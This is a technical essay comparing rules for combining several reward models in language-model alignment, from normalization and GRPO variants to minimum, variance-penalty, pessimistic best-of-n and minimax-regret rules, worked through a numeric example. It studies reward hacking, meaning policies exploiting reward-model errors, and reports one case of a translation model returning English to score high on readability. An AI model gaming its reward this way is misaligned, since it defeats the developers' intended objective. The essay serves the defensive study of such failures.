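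Fixed statistics keep A ahead of B whatever else is in the pool. But they also give E a z-score of 9.6 from R1, which is enough for E to win. Clipping z-scores at 3 removes that advantage without affecting A, B or C, though E would win again if δ were above about 5.6.

Normalizing with statistics from the pool can even bring back the cycle. With only two responses, the one a model scores higher gets a z-score of 1 and the other gets −1, so choosing by the mean becomes a majority vote, which picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any statistical normalization computed separately for each choice. They recommend computing one scale across all the choices a person might face, which also allows the stakes for a theory to be higher in some choices than in others. For a reward model, that would mean estimating one SD over many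 prompts, and someone would have to decide which prompts and responses to include.

### Nash voting and variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman developed two reinforcement learning methods that implement equal say. They compared the methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one.

In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions. The votes are weighted by credence, and the theories learn to spend their budgets strategically against one another. In variance voting, the theories can't vote strategically. The agent takes the action a that maximizes

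sum over theories of credence · (Q(a) − mean of Q) / √(average variance of Q)

where Q(a) is the total future value that the theory expects from a. The mean covers the actions available at that moment, while the variance is averaged over the situations the agent encounters.

When there was only one decision to make, the stakes did not affect the result of Nash voting. Each theory used its whole voting budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. In one version, utilitarianism favoured pushing a large man onto the track, a rule-based theory favoured doing nothing, and diverting the trolley was an acceptable compromise for both. Nash voting essentially never chose to divert. Variance voting did when the credences were close, and it gave utilitarianism more weight as the number of people at risk rose.

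Variance voting did worse when the researchers added a "doomsday" button that harms a great many people. Pressing it was never the best option under either theory, but adding it increased the variance of the utilitarian scores more than the variance of the other theory's scores. This weakened the utilitarian vote on every other option, and in many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The button distorts the scale as E does, but from the low end. Nash voting was unaffected, though its training was often unstable.

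Finding compromises matters more in an ensemble than strategic voting does, so variance voting is the better model, provided that rare extreme responses can't determine how the scores are scaled.

### Bounding each score before adding

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a Bradley–Terry score doesn't measure usefulness. Suppose people prefer one response to a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores with β at 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by 10, although the two are almost equally good. The researchers replace each score with

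u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(reference))

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. This is the log of the probability that people prefer y to the reference. It can't exceed zero, and it reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01.

Adding these logs across models multiplies the probabilities. If judgments on the different criteria are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every criterion. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the balanced response has a higher transformed sum because the product of its probabilities is 1.8 times as large.

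In the running example, let each model's reference be its middle score among A, B and C, which is 3 for R1, 3 for R2 and 8 for R3. The chance of beating all three references is 9.8% for C, 5.7% for A, 0.9% for B and 0.002% for E. C wins because no model scores it more than a point below that model's reference. R1's score of 20 for E can't offset E's low chance of beating the other references, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

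The transformed score is bounded above but falls almost linearly below the reference, so a model that wrongly scores a good response very low can still make it lose. The winner still depends on the offsets, so if every reference were 0, B would win instead of C. In the researchers' experiments, applying the log-sigmoid without first subtracting a reference did worse than using the raw reward.

They tested the sum on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted averages of the raw scores, both in best-of-n up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning. It was already ahead at low KL divergence, where the policy had little chance to exploit the reward models' faults, so Wang and his co-authors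 attribute most of that lead to the better balance between criteria. At high KL divergence, the raw average deteriorated and the gap widened. A larger reward model judged the wins, but it was trained on the same preference data and may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

Requiring success on every criterion makes sense when the models measure different things, but it counts the same judgment three times when all three models estimate the same reward.

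### Separate standardization in group-based training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them for each response and then standardize the totals.

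*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that when raw rewards are added, the one with the largest standard deviation (SD) dominates. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its SD divided by the SD of the total. For two rewards with SDs of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71.

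They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. An LLM judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% after separate standardization. The other two models they trained for Japanese didn't fail this badly under GRPO, but separate standardization still did better.

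Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia propose nearly the same change in *GDPO* (2026), with a further standardization over the whole batch. On mathematics problems with a length limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.4% on the AIME competition, against 23.1% with GRPO, and broke the limit less often. (It got 29.8% before training, when 92% of its answers were too long.)

In a group containing A, B, C and E, adding the rewards first gives E an advantage of 1.7 and the other three negative advantages, so training moves towards E. Standardizing each reward first gives E the lowest advantage of the four.

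### How the weights drift

Standardizing each reward separately makes their relative weights depend on the current policy, because one point from a model counts for 1/SD and the SD changes as the policy learns. For example, suppose a reward is 1 when the format is correct and 0 otherwise. When half the responses pass, the SD is 0.5, so a pass scores 2 standardized points more than a fail. When 99% pass, the SD is about 0.1 and the difference is about 10 points. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) rejects separate standardization partly for this reason, since it can change which response ranks higher under the intended total. Adding the rewards before standardizing avoids the problem, because all the rewards in a group are then divided by the same SD.

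In the running example, drift can change which response has the highest mean score. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely, the groups are large, and each update slightly favours responses with higher average z-scores. A has the highest average at first and becomes more common, while B declines fastest. When the policy produces A about 69% of the time, C 24% and B 7%, A and C have the same average. As B becomes rarer still, C moves ahead. With B nearly gone, each model's SD depends almost entirely on its gap between A and C, so the three models have roughly equal weight, and two of them score C above A. With fixed statistics, A would have stayed ahead.

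Ecoffet and Lehman's method has the same circularity, because its variances depend on the policy that the variances help to choose. The variances converged in their experiments, but they also constructed a case in which the variances cannot converge.

Small SDs cause problems even with a single reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. A group of responses with nearly equal rewards can therefore produce a large update that is mostly noise. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* sets a minimum SD in the stage of training that rewards efficiency, when most attempts already succeed.

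In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that a reward that is close to its maximum keeps its influence as long as its scores vary within groups. They multiply each standardized reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how far its average has risen towards its maximum and γ controls how strong the correction is. With γ at 1, a format reward at 95% of its maximum gets a tenth of the weight of a correctness reward at 50%. This method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, though with only one training run per setting. The weights still drift towards whatever the policy does worst, which is unhelpful if the remaining failures are impossible to fix.

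Even when rewards are well scaled, their weights may not determine which one training prioritizes. In the *GDPO* experiments, halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness, based on four failed variants of GDPO. This evidence is weak, since one of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory.

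The simplest way to prevent drift is to freeze the scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical system that takes each reward's mean and SD from a reference set, keeps them fixed during training, and clips the resulting z-scores to between −δ and δ. *ORPG* (2026) likewise uses fixed statistics from held-out data to calibrate helpfulness and safety scores. In the running example, freezing and clipping keeps A as the winner and stops E. But clipping also hides real differences beyond the limit. If a policy improves a great deal, most of its responses may eventually score δ on one of the models, and that model's scores will no longer affect the choice between them.

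## Minimum and variance-penalty rules

Clipping limits how much one high score can add to a response's total. The minimum rule removes that influence altogether by counting only the lowest score that any model gives:

minimum(y) = the smallest of r₁(y), …, r_m(y)

The variance penalty keeps the mean but subtracts points when the models disagree:

penalized(y) = mean(y) − λ · variance(y)

Here variance(y) is the average squared distance of the m scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Coste and colleagues call the minimum rule worst-case optimization and the variance-penalty rule uncertainty-weighted optimization.

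| Response | Mean | Lowest score | Variance | Penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 1 | 8.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 4.33 | 3 | 1.56 | 3.56 |
| C | 4.67 | 2 | 9.56 | −0.11 |
| E | 6.67 | 0 | 88.89 | −37.78 |

The minimum rule picks B, even though two models score A higher. The variance penalty picks E when λ is below about 0.021, A when it is between 0.021 and 0.094, and B above that. C never wins, because A has both a higher mean and a lower variance.

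### One accurate model is enough, and so is one mistaken one

Under the minimum rule, a response's combined score can't exceed the score that any single model gives it, so a policy can exploit the rule only by finding responses that every model overrates. If each of three models independently overrates 1% of responses by a wide margin, a sample of 1,000 responses will almost certainly contain some that at least one model overrates this badly, but it has only a 0.1% chance of containing one that all three do. If the models share their errors, the rule gives much less protection.

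Coste and colleagues conclude that optimization won't lead to overoptimization as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. That is slightly too strong. Suppose one response is truly worth 10 and has a lowest score of 2, while another is worth 5 and has a lowest score of 4. The minimum rule picks the second, so the combined score rises while true quality falls. Their argument does prove that true quality can't fall below the combined score.

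However, one model can veto a good response by mistakenly giving it a low score. If R1 and R2 scored a response 10 and R3 mistakenly scored it 2, it would lose to B. The risk grows with the size of the ensemble. If each model wrongly gives a very low score to 5% of good responses, independently of the others, three models veto 14% of them, five veto 23% and ten veto 40%.

When the models represent different groups of people, a low score may not be a mistake. The minimum rule picks the response with the highest score from its least satisfied group, which reflects a recognizable view of fairness. But the rule requires comparing scores between groups, and a group that scored every response lower than the other groups did would determine the choice for every prompt.

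### How offsets can change the winner

Each model adds an arbitrary constant, its offset, to all its scores on a prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the models' offsets differ. In the running example, changing just one model's offset can make any of the four responses win.

| Change | Lowest score of A | B | C | E | Winner |
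|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Subtract 3 from R3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | C |
| Add 3 to R2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Subtract 7 from R1 | −1 | −4 | −5 | 0 | E |

No model's ranking changes in any of these cases. In the last one, R1's scores for A, B and C are low enough to rule out all three, so E wins even though both of the other models rank it last. The rule's protection against E therefore depends on the models' scores having a common zero.

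The variance penalty has the same problem. With λ at 0.5, subtracting 3 from R3 changes its winner from B to C as well.

To fix the constant, Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training loss. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + η · (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))²

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the extra term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the sums away from zero. In a loss to be minimized, it has the intended effect.) The first term ignores the offset, and the second is smallest when the two scores add up to zero. Models trained on the same pairs therefore all measure from roughly the same point, the average of the training responses to that prompt. Models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, have no free offset and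 need no correction.

The choice of zero still affects the result. If the training pairs covered A, B and C equally, each model's scores for the three would average about zero. The lowest scores would then be −2.3 for A, −3 for B and −1.7 for C, so C would win instead of B. The correction is also less reliable when the models are trained on different responses, because each model's zero is then the average of a different set. This might happen if each model represents a different group of annotators. Minimax regret avoids the problem by measuring each model's scores from that model's highest score.

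### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can give the models unequal weights q₁, …, q_m in order to make a response's average score as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The response's combined score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

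minimum over q of [ sum of qᵢ · rᵢ(y) + β · KL(q‖equal weights) ]

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best weights for the adversary are proportional to exp(−rᵢ(y)/β), so low scores count most. Let M be the average of exp(−rᵢ(y)/β) over the models. The ratio of qᵢ to an equal weight is then exp(−rᵢ(y)/β)/M, and its logarithm is −rᵢ(y)/β − log M. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms under the weights q. Multiplied by β, it equals minus the weighted average score, minus β log M. The weighted average cancels, which leaves

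score(y) = −β · log( average of exp(−rᵢ(y)/β) )

With β = 1 and the original offsets, this gives scores of 2.09 for A, 3.75 for B, 2.78 for C and 0.41 for E, so B wins. For A, the adversary puts 99% of the weight on R2, the only model that gives A a low score.

The three rules come out as follows:

- **Mean.** When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β. The logarithm of the average is then close to −mean/β, and the formula gives the mean.
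- **Minimum.** Taking the lowest score out of the average leaves the lowest score plus a correction between 0 and β log m. As β approaches zero, the correction disappears.
- **Variance penalty.** Expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives mean − variance/(2β), followed by terms that depend on the skew and higher features of the scores. Dropping those terms leaves the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution.

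In the running example, E wins when β is above about 21, A wins between 5.6 and 21, and B wins below 5.6.

Training a policy on one reward model alone, with a KL penalty of strength β, multiplies each response's probability by exp(rᵢ(y)/β) before rescaling. Training on the mean uses the geometric mean of these factors. Training on Hahami and colleagues' score, with the same β, uses their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest factors.

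It is less clear why a developer should assume an adversary. The same paper uses a Bayesian argument to derive an optimistic formula, which reverses the signs so that disagreement raises a response's score. At β = 1, this formula gives E a score of 18.9, far higher than any other response. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism. The better argument for caution is that search selects for responses that some model overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) rejects the idea that the mean is uniquely correct, because different rules trade off bias and variance differently.

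Hahami and colleagues present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default that needs no tuning, with β taken from the policy's KL penalty. They acknowledge that the KL penalty and the penalty on the adversary play different roles, and that they equate the strengths of the two for simplicity. How far a policy may move from its starting point is little evidence of how wrong the reward models are.

### When the variance penalty falls below every score

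With λ at 0.5, E's penalized score is −37.8, although no model scores it below 0. A's is 0.67, although its lowest score is 1. The variance grows with the square of the disagreement, so when the models disagree widely enough, the penalized score falls below every model's score. An adversary who only reweights the models could not produce such a score, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores. The full formula stays in that range because it includes the dropped terms.

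The variance term penalizes a response for an unusually high score as well as an unusually low one. Raising a model's score lowers the penalized score if that model's score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point when λ is 0.5. If R3 gave C a score of 4 instead of 9, C's penalized score would rise from −0.11 to 2.67.

As a result, the variance penalty can reverse a unanimous preference. All three models score D, the slightly worse copy of B, below B, but D's scores are closer together, so D beats B when λ is above 1.33. At β = 0.1, the recommended default is λ = 5, and the winner is F, the empty reply that every model scores 0. F has no variance, so its score stays at 0, while D falls to −1.6 and B to −3.4. The full formula at the same β gives B 3.11 and still picks it. The minimum rule also can't reverse a unanimous preference, because if every model scores one response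 above another, its lowest score is higher too.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the later terms. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five models. Their formula divides the squared distances by m − 1 instead of m, which makes the penalty 50% larger for three models. A combined score below every member's score can also be reasonable if the members are a small sample from a wide range of plausible rewards, because the true reward may be lower than all of their scores.

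Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead, so the penalty grows in proportion to the disagreement. The scores become 2.1 for A, 3.1 for B, 1.6 for C and −2.8 for E. B still wins, and E's score is much less extreme.

### A worst case for the whole policy

The minimum rule can use a different model as the worst case for each response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) instead look for a single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole, and prove in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately.

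In the running example, always returning B has a worst-case average score of 3, under R1. A policy that returns B two-thirds of the time, C two-ninths and E one-ninth averages 4.67 under all three models, the highest possible worst case. It includes E because R1's score of 20 for E makes up for R1's low scores for B and C. Applying the minimum to a policy's average scores, rather than to each response's scores, gives up less reward but can include a response that exploits one model.

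Zhang and colleagues use one reward model instead of an ensemble. They take the worst case over changes to its last layer that are plausible given its training data. They also subtract the average score of a set of reference responses, which keeps the method from being too pessimistic. If the reference responses answer the same prompt, the subtraction also cancels the offset.

### Pessimism without explicit reward models

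Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model, but the policy it trains gives each response an implicit reward of β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus an unknown constant for each prompt. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to these implicit rewards in a method called PEPO.

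PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using small add-on modules instead of full copies of the language model. It then gives each response a probability proportional to

minimum over policies i of [ πᵢ(y) · exp(−ζᵢ) ]

so a response is likely only if every policy finds it fairly likely. The correction ζᵢ deals with the offset. It is the average of log(πᵢ/π₀) over responses to the same prompt in the subsets that policy i did not train on. Without it, the policies' implicit rewards would have different zeros, even though each policy's probabilities add up to 1.

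Suppose three policies have learned the scores of R1, R2 and R3 with β = 1, starting from a policy that produces A, B and C equally often. If the data used for each correction also covers the three responses equally, PEPO returns C 56% of the time, A 29% and B 15%. C is the most common because the correction centres each policy's implicit rewards on their average, as Eisenstein and colleagues' loss does for reward models.

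Calculating these probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response. PEPO avoids this by drawing a response from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much less likely it is under the others. The more the policies disagree, the more draws it rejects. A faster version approximates this by applying the minimum to each token, or piece of a word.

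Barla and colleagues prove that, with enough data, PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data covers well. The guarantee for ordinary direct preference optimization is weaker because it requires the data to cover the responses of every possible policy, including bad ones. Some earlier pessimistic methods match PEPO's guarantee, but they can only be used if the distribution that produced the training responses is known. The proof assumes a finite table of prompts and responses with a separate value for each entry. In the paper's first version, the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is so large for real text that the bound is of little use there.

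The experiments used four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, trained on comparisons between other models' responses. Ordinary direct preference optimization improved for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO kept a higher win rate against the initial model. PEPO still declined somewhat on Llama-3.1-8B, where the exact version's win rate fell from 72.7% after one pass to 69.1% after three, and the faster version's fell from 67.8% to 65.3%.

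### Pessimism in best-of-n selection

A developer with only one reward model has no disagreement to measure, but can still be cautious about responses that the starting policy rarely writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse why this helps. They measure the reward model's error by ε², its average squared error on the starting policy's responses, and compare the selected response with those of a better target policy. Coverage, C, is the target policy's average of π*(y)/π₀(y), so it is large when the starting policy rarely writes the target's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

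R · C/n + √(n · ε²)

where R is the range of possible rewards. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall really does grow like the second term.

E shows how a rare error can do this. If the starting policy produces E once in 1,000 responses and R1 overrates it by 20 points, E adds only 400/1,000 = 0.4 to R1's average squared error. But at n = 1,000, √(n · 0.4) is 20, the full size of the error.

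The best choice of n gives a shortfall of about (R · C · ε²)^(1/3). For R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that means n of about 100 and a shortfall of about 0.1. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of √(C · ε²), and √(C · ε²) is about 0.03 here. The researchers reach this rate, up to a constant, with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Instead of returning the highest-scoring response, it samples responses with probability

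π₀(y) · max(0, r(y) − c)/β

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. This maximizes the average reward minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. With rewards between 0 and 20 and β at 1, KL-penalized training can make a response up to 485 million times as likely relative to another. InferenceTimePessimism can make a response at most 21 times as likely as it was. E would therefore appear in at most 2.1% of outputs, up to sampling error, however large n became.

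For a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. But the best β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know, so β still needs tuning. The measured benefit also varied with the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest of four reward models did 5.6% worse than the starting policy (Phi-3-Mini), while the pessimistic method did 0.9% better. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better than the pessimistic method, though the differences were within the margin of error.

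Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this method is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. They subtract a separate penalty from each response's score. The penalty is the error of a small network, trained on typical responses, in predicting the reward model's internal features for that response. They prove that this beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. They also tested it on three sets of reasoning problems, training the network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

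| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three, but ignoring the reward model worked even better on two of them. These results are at least as much evidence that the reward model was poor as they are that combining it with a penalty is a good rule.

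### Adjusting the pessimism to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of pessimism varies from prompt to prompt. Their method samples from the candidate responses with weights

[1 + (α − 1) · r(y)/t]^(1/(α − 1))

where scores run from 0 to 1 and t sets how strongly the method favours high scores. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in KL-penalized training. At α = 2 they are linear, much as in InferenceTimePessimism. With t at 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

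The method calculates α from the distribution of the highest scores. It takes the top K of n scores and averages log((1 − s)/(1 − r)), where r is each of those scores in turn and s is the next score below them. This average, κ, is called the Hill estimator, and it is large when the top scores are much closer to 1 than s is. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value.

The theory supports this choice at the two extremes. Hsu and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall is lowest as α approaches 2 when many responses score near the maximum. Favouring the very highest scores then gains little and exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. When high scores are rare, the bound is lowest as α approaches 1, because only steep weights can pick out the few good responses. However, a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a better response, and the formula that connects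 the two extremes is a heuristic.

The tests used three sets of exam-style problems and one set of general instructions, with up to 1,024 samples. Ordinary best-of-n typically improved and then declined as n grew. InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. The researchers warn that κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples and can mislead when the scores form several clusters.

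A more basic limitation is that κ describes the scores but doesn't measure their accuracy. In the problem-solving tests, κ₀ was the median κ across prompts, so half the prompts got an α above 1.5 and half below, however good the reward model was. An ensemble could provide some of this information, because disagreement among its models about the top responses is evidence that at least one is scoring them wrongly.

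## Minimax regret

The minimum rule and the variance penalty both depend on each model's offset. Minimax regret removes the offset by comparing a response with the best one available according to the same model. The regret of response y under model i is

regretᵢ(y) = (highest score model i gives any response in the pool) − rᵢ(y)

The rule picks the response with the smallest maximum regret across the models. In the running example, the highest scores are 6 for R1, 6 for R2 and 9 for R3.

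| Response | Regret under R1 | R2 | R3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

C wins, although R1 and R2 both prefer B to it.

Textbooks usually credit the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage and his article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) called the quantity "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional a word. He gave much of the credit to another statistician, Abraham Wald.

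### Measuring from each model's best score

Adding a constant to all of a model's scores raises its highest score by the same amount, so the regrets don't change. Minimax regret is the minimum rule applied after subtracting each model's highest score from its scores.

Savage showed why this matters with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder has a payoff of −1. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. If the ladder is defective, following a test that is wrong 1% of the time has an average payoff of −1.09, slightly worse than replacing the ladder. Someone who maximizes the worst-case payoff will therefore replace the ladder whatever the test shows. Minimax regret gives the more sensible answer of following the test, because replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, while following the test has an average regret of at most 0.09. The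 minimum rule fails in the same way as maximizing the worst-case payoff when one reward model's scores are all far below the others'.

Minimax regret still depends on the scale of the scores. If R2's scores were twice as large, B would win with a largest regret of 5, compared with 6 for C and 10 for A. Multiplying R2's scores by anything above about 1.67 makes B win. But like the minimum rule, minimax regret never reverses a unanimous preference.

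### How a larger pool changes the choice

Each model's highest score depends on which responses are in the pool. Suppose search finds a response G that R1 scores at 10 and the other two models score at 0.

| Pool | A | B | C | New response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 4 | – | C |
| A, B, C and G (10, 0, 0) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | A |
| A, B, C and E (20, 0, 0) | 14 | 17 | 18 | 9 | E |

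G's largest regret is 9, so G doesn't win. But adding G raises R1's highest score from 6 to 10, which raises C's regret under R1 from 4 to 8. A's regret under R1 rises only to 4, so A's largest regret is still 5. The choice therefore moves from C to A, even though no model has changed its scores for either of them.

With E in the pool instead, R1's highest score is 20. A, B and C now all have their largest regret under R1, and E wins because its largest regret is only 9. In general, if R1 gives the new response a score of x and the other models give it 0, C wins when x is below 7, A wins between 7 and 15, and the new response wins above 15. The mean happens to switch to the new response at 15 too.

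An exploit of one model thus raises that model's highest score, which increases every other response's regret under it. If the increase is large enough, each ordinary response has its largest regret under that model, and the rule ranks the ordinary responses by that model's scores alone. The rule is meant to protect against a large shortfall under any model, but in this case it follows the model with the largest errors. With E in the pool, the order is A, B, C, which is R1's ranking.

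Search makes this more likely because a larger sample can only raise a model's highest score. If all the models had similar errors, their highest scores would tend to rise together and the choice would change less. The danger comes from a model that occasionally overrates a response by far more than the others do.

Only a response that sets a new highest score can affect the comparison between two others. D, the worse copy of B that made B the Borda winner, therefore has no effect.

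Rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 within the pool stops E from winning. The largest regrets become 0.83 for A, 0.94 for B, and 1 for both C and E, so A wins. But without E, the rescaled rule produces a tie among A, B and C, because each is some model's lowest-ranked response and so has a regret of 1. The result also depends on the worst response in the pool. If the policy produced gibberish that every model scored −20, all three ranges would widen, and E would win with a largest regret of 0.31 to A's 0.35.

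A developer could instead keep each model's standard fixed at its highest score among A, B and C. E's largest regret would still be 9, and C would win. But this would be the minimum rule with fixed offsets, and the largest regret would no longer limit how far the choice falls short of the best response in the pool.

### Axioms for choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists call this kind of problem a game against nature. A person chooses a row of a table without knowing which column will apply, and has no probabilities for the columns. For an ensemble, the rows are responses and the columns are reward models. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for such games by the axioms they satisfy. Three of his conditions separate the rules here:

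- Adding a constant to one model's scores should not change the ranking of responses.
- Adding a response should not change the ranking of the others.
- Adding an exact copy of a model should not change the ranking.

| Rule | Constant added | Response added | Model copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Satisfies | Satisfies | Fails |
| Minimum | Fails | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Minimax regret | Satisfies | Fails | Satisfies |

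Milnor showed that no rule satisfies all three along with a few basic requirements, such as treating the models alike and respecting unanimous preferences.

The third condition matters for ensembles whose members are nearly identical. Adding a second copy of R2 would make B win under the mean, with 4.75 against 4.25 for C and 4.0 for A, even though the copy adds no information. Minimax regret would still choose C. The drawback is that the number of models supporting a response makes no difference. Savage discussed a version of the rule for groups and called it "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason. If 99 reward models represent one group's preferences and a single model represents another's, the single model has as much influence as the 99.

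These axioms do not always single out one rule. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms for the minimum rule require it only if the possible payoffs in different columns overlap. If one model scored every response below all the other models' scores, a rule that ignored that model would also satisfy the axioms. They report that the axioms for minimax regret depend on a similar condition.

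The statistician Herman Chernoff based an objection on the second condition. Savage compared the problem to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. The move from C to A when G joins the pool is the same kind of switch. Savage agreed that such a rule can't be identifying the best option, but he defended it as a rule of thumb for people who can't say which option is best. He argued that anyone whose ranking of options is consistent and satisfies a basic principle of rational choice is in effect using probabilities, which these people lack.

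He found the switch less strange when a group makes the choice. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck once some members learn that they could have goose. The same could be true of reward models that represent people, if one group really values G, but this is a poor defence of the switch when G's high score is an error in R1.

The main argument for minimax regret is that, whichever model is right, the response it chooses falls short of the best available one by no more than that response's largest regret. Unlike the argument for the mean, this guarantee doesn't assume that every model is equally likely to be right. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule to elected officials, who may have to justify a decision after its results are known.

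Savage thought the guarantee was persuasive only when the largest regret is small. In the running example, the largest regret from choosing C is 4 points, the whole gap between R1's highest and lowest scores for A, B and C. With a gap that large, R1 predicts under the Bradley–Terry formula that 98% of people would prefer A to C. The case for choosing C is therefore weak by Savage's test.

He also showed how ignoring probabilities can lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone in 1954 offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, one would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone at the time would have thought the bet a bad one. Similarly, a developer who knows that R1's very high scores are usually faults should use that knowledge.

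### The voting rule also called minimax

Voting theorists use the name minimax for a different rule, also called the Simpson–Kramer method. It picks the response whose worst majority defeat is smallest. It uses only the number of models on each side of a comparison, so neither offsets nor scales affect it. It chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one.

Minimax regret doesn't settle the running example. A, B and C each lose one contest by two votes to one, so they tie. E loses all three of its contests, but also by two to one, so it ties with them.

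The method can choose a response that loses to every other. Suppose there are nine reward models, three with each of the example's rankings, and four of the nine share a fault that puts E first while the other five put it last. A, B and C each lose one contest by six votes to three. E loses every contest, but only by five to four, so its worst defeat is the smallest and the method chooses it. Borda count and maximal lotteries never choose a response that loses to every other.

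### Minimax regret over whole policies

A policy can reduce the largest regret by mixing responses. Write Mᵢ for model i's highest score and π(y) for the probability of returning y. The best mixture solves a linear program:

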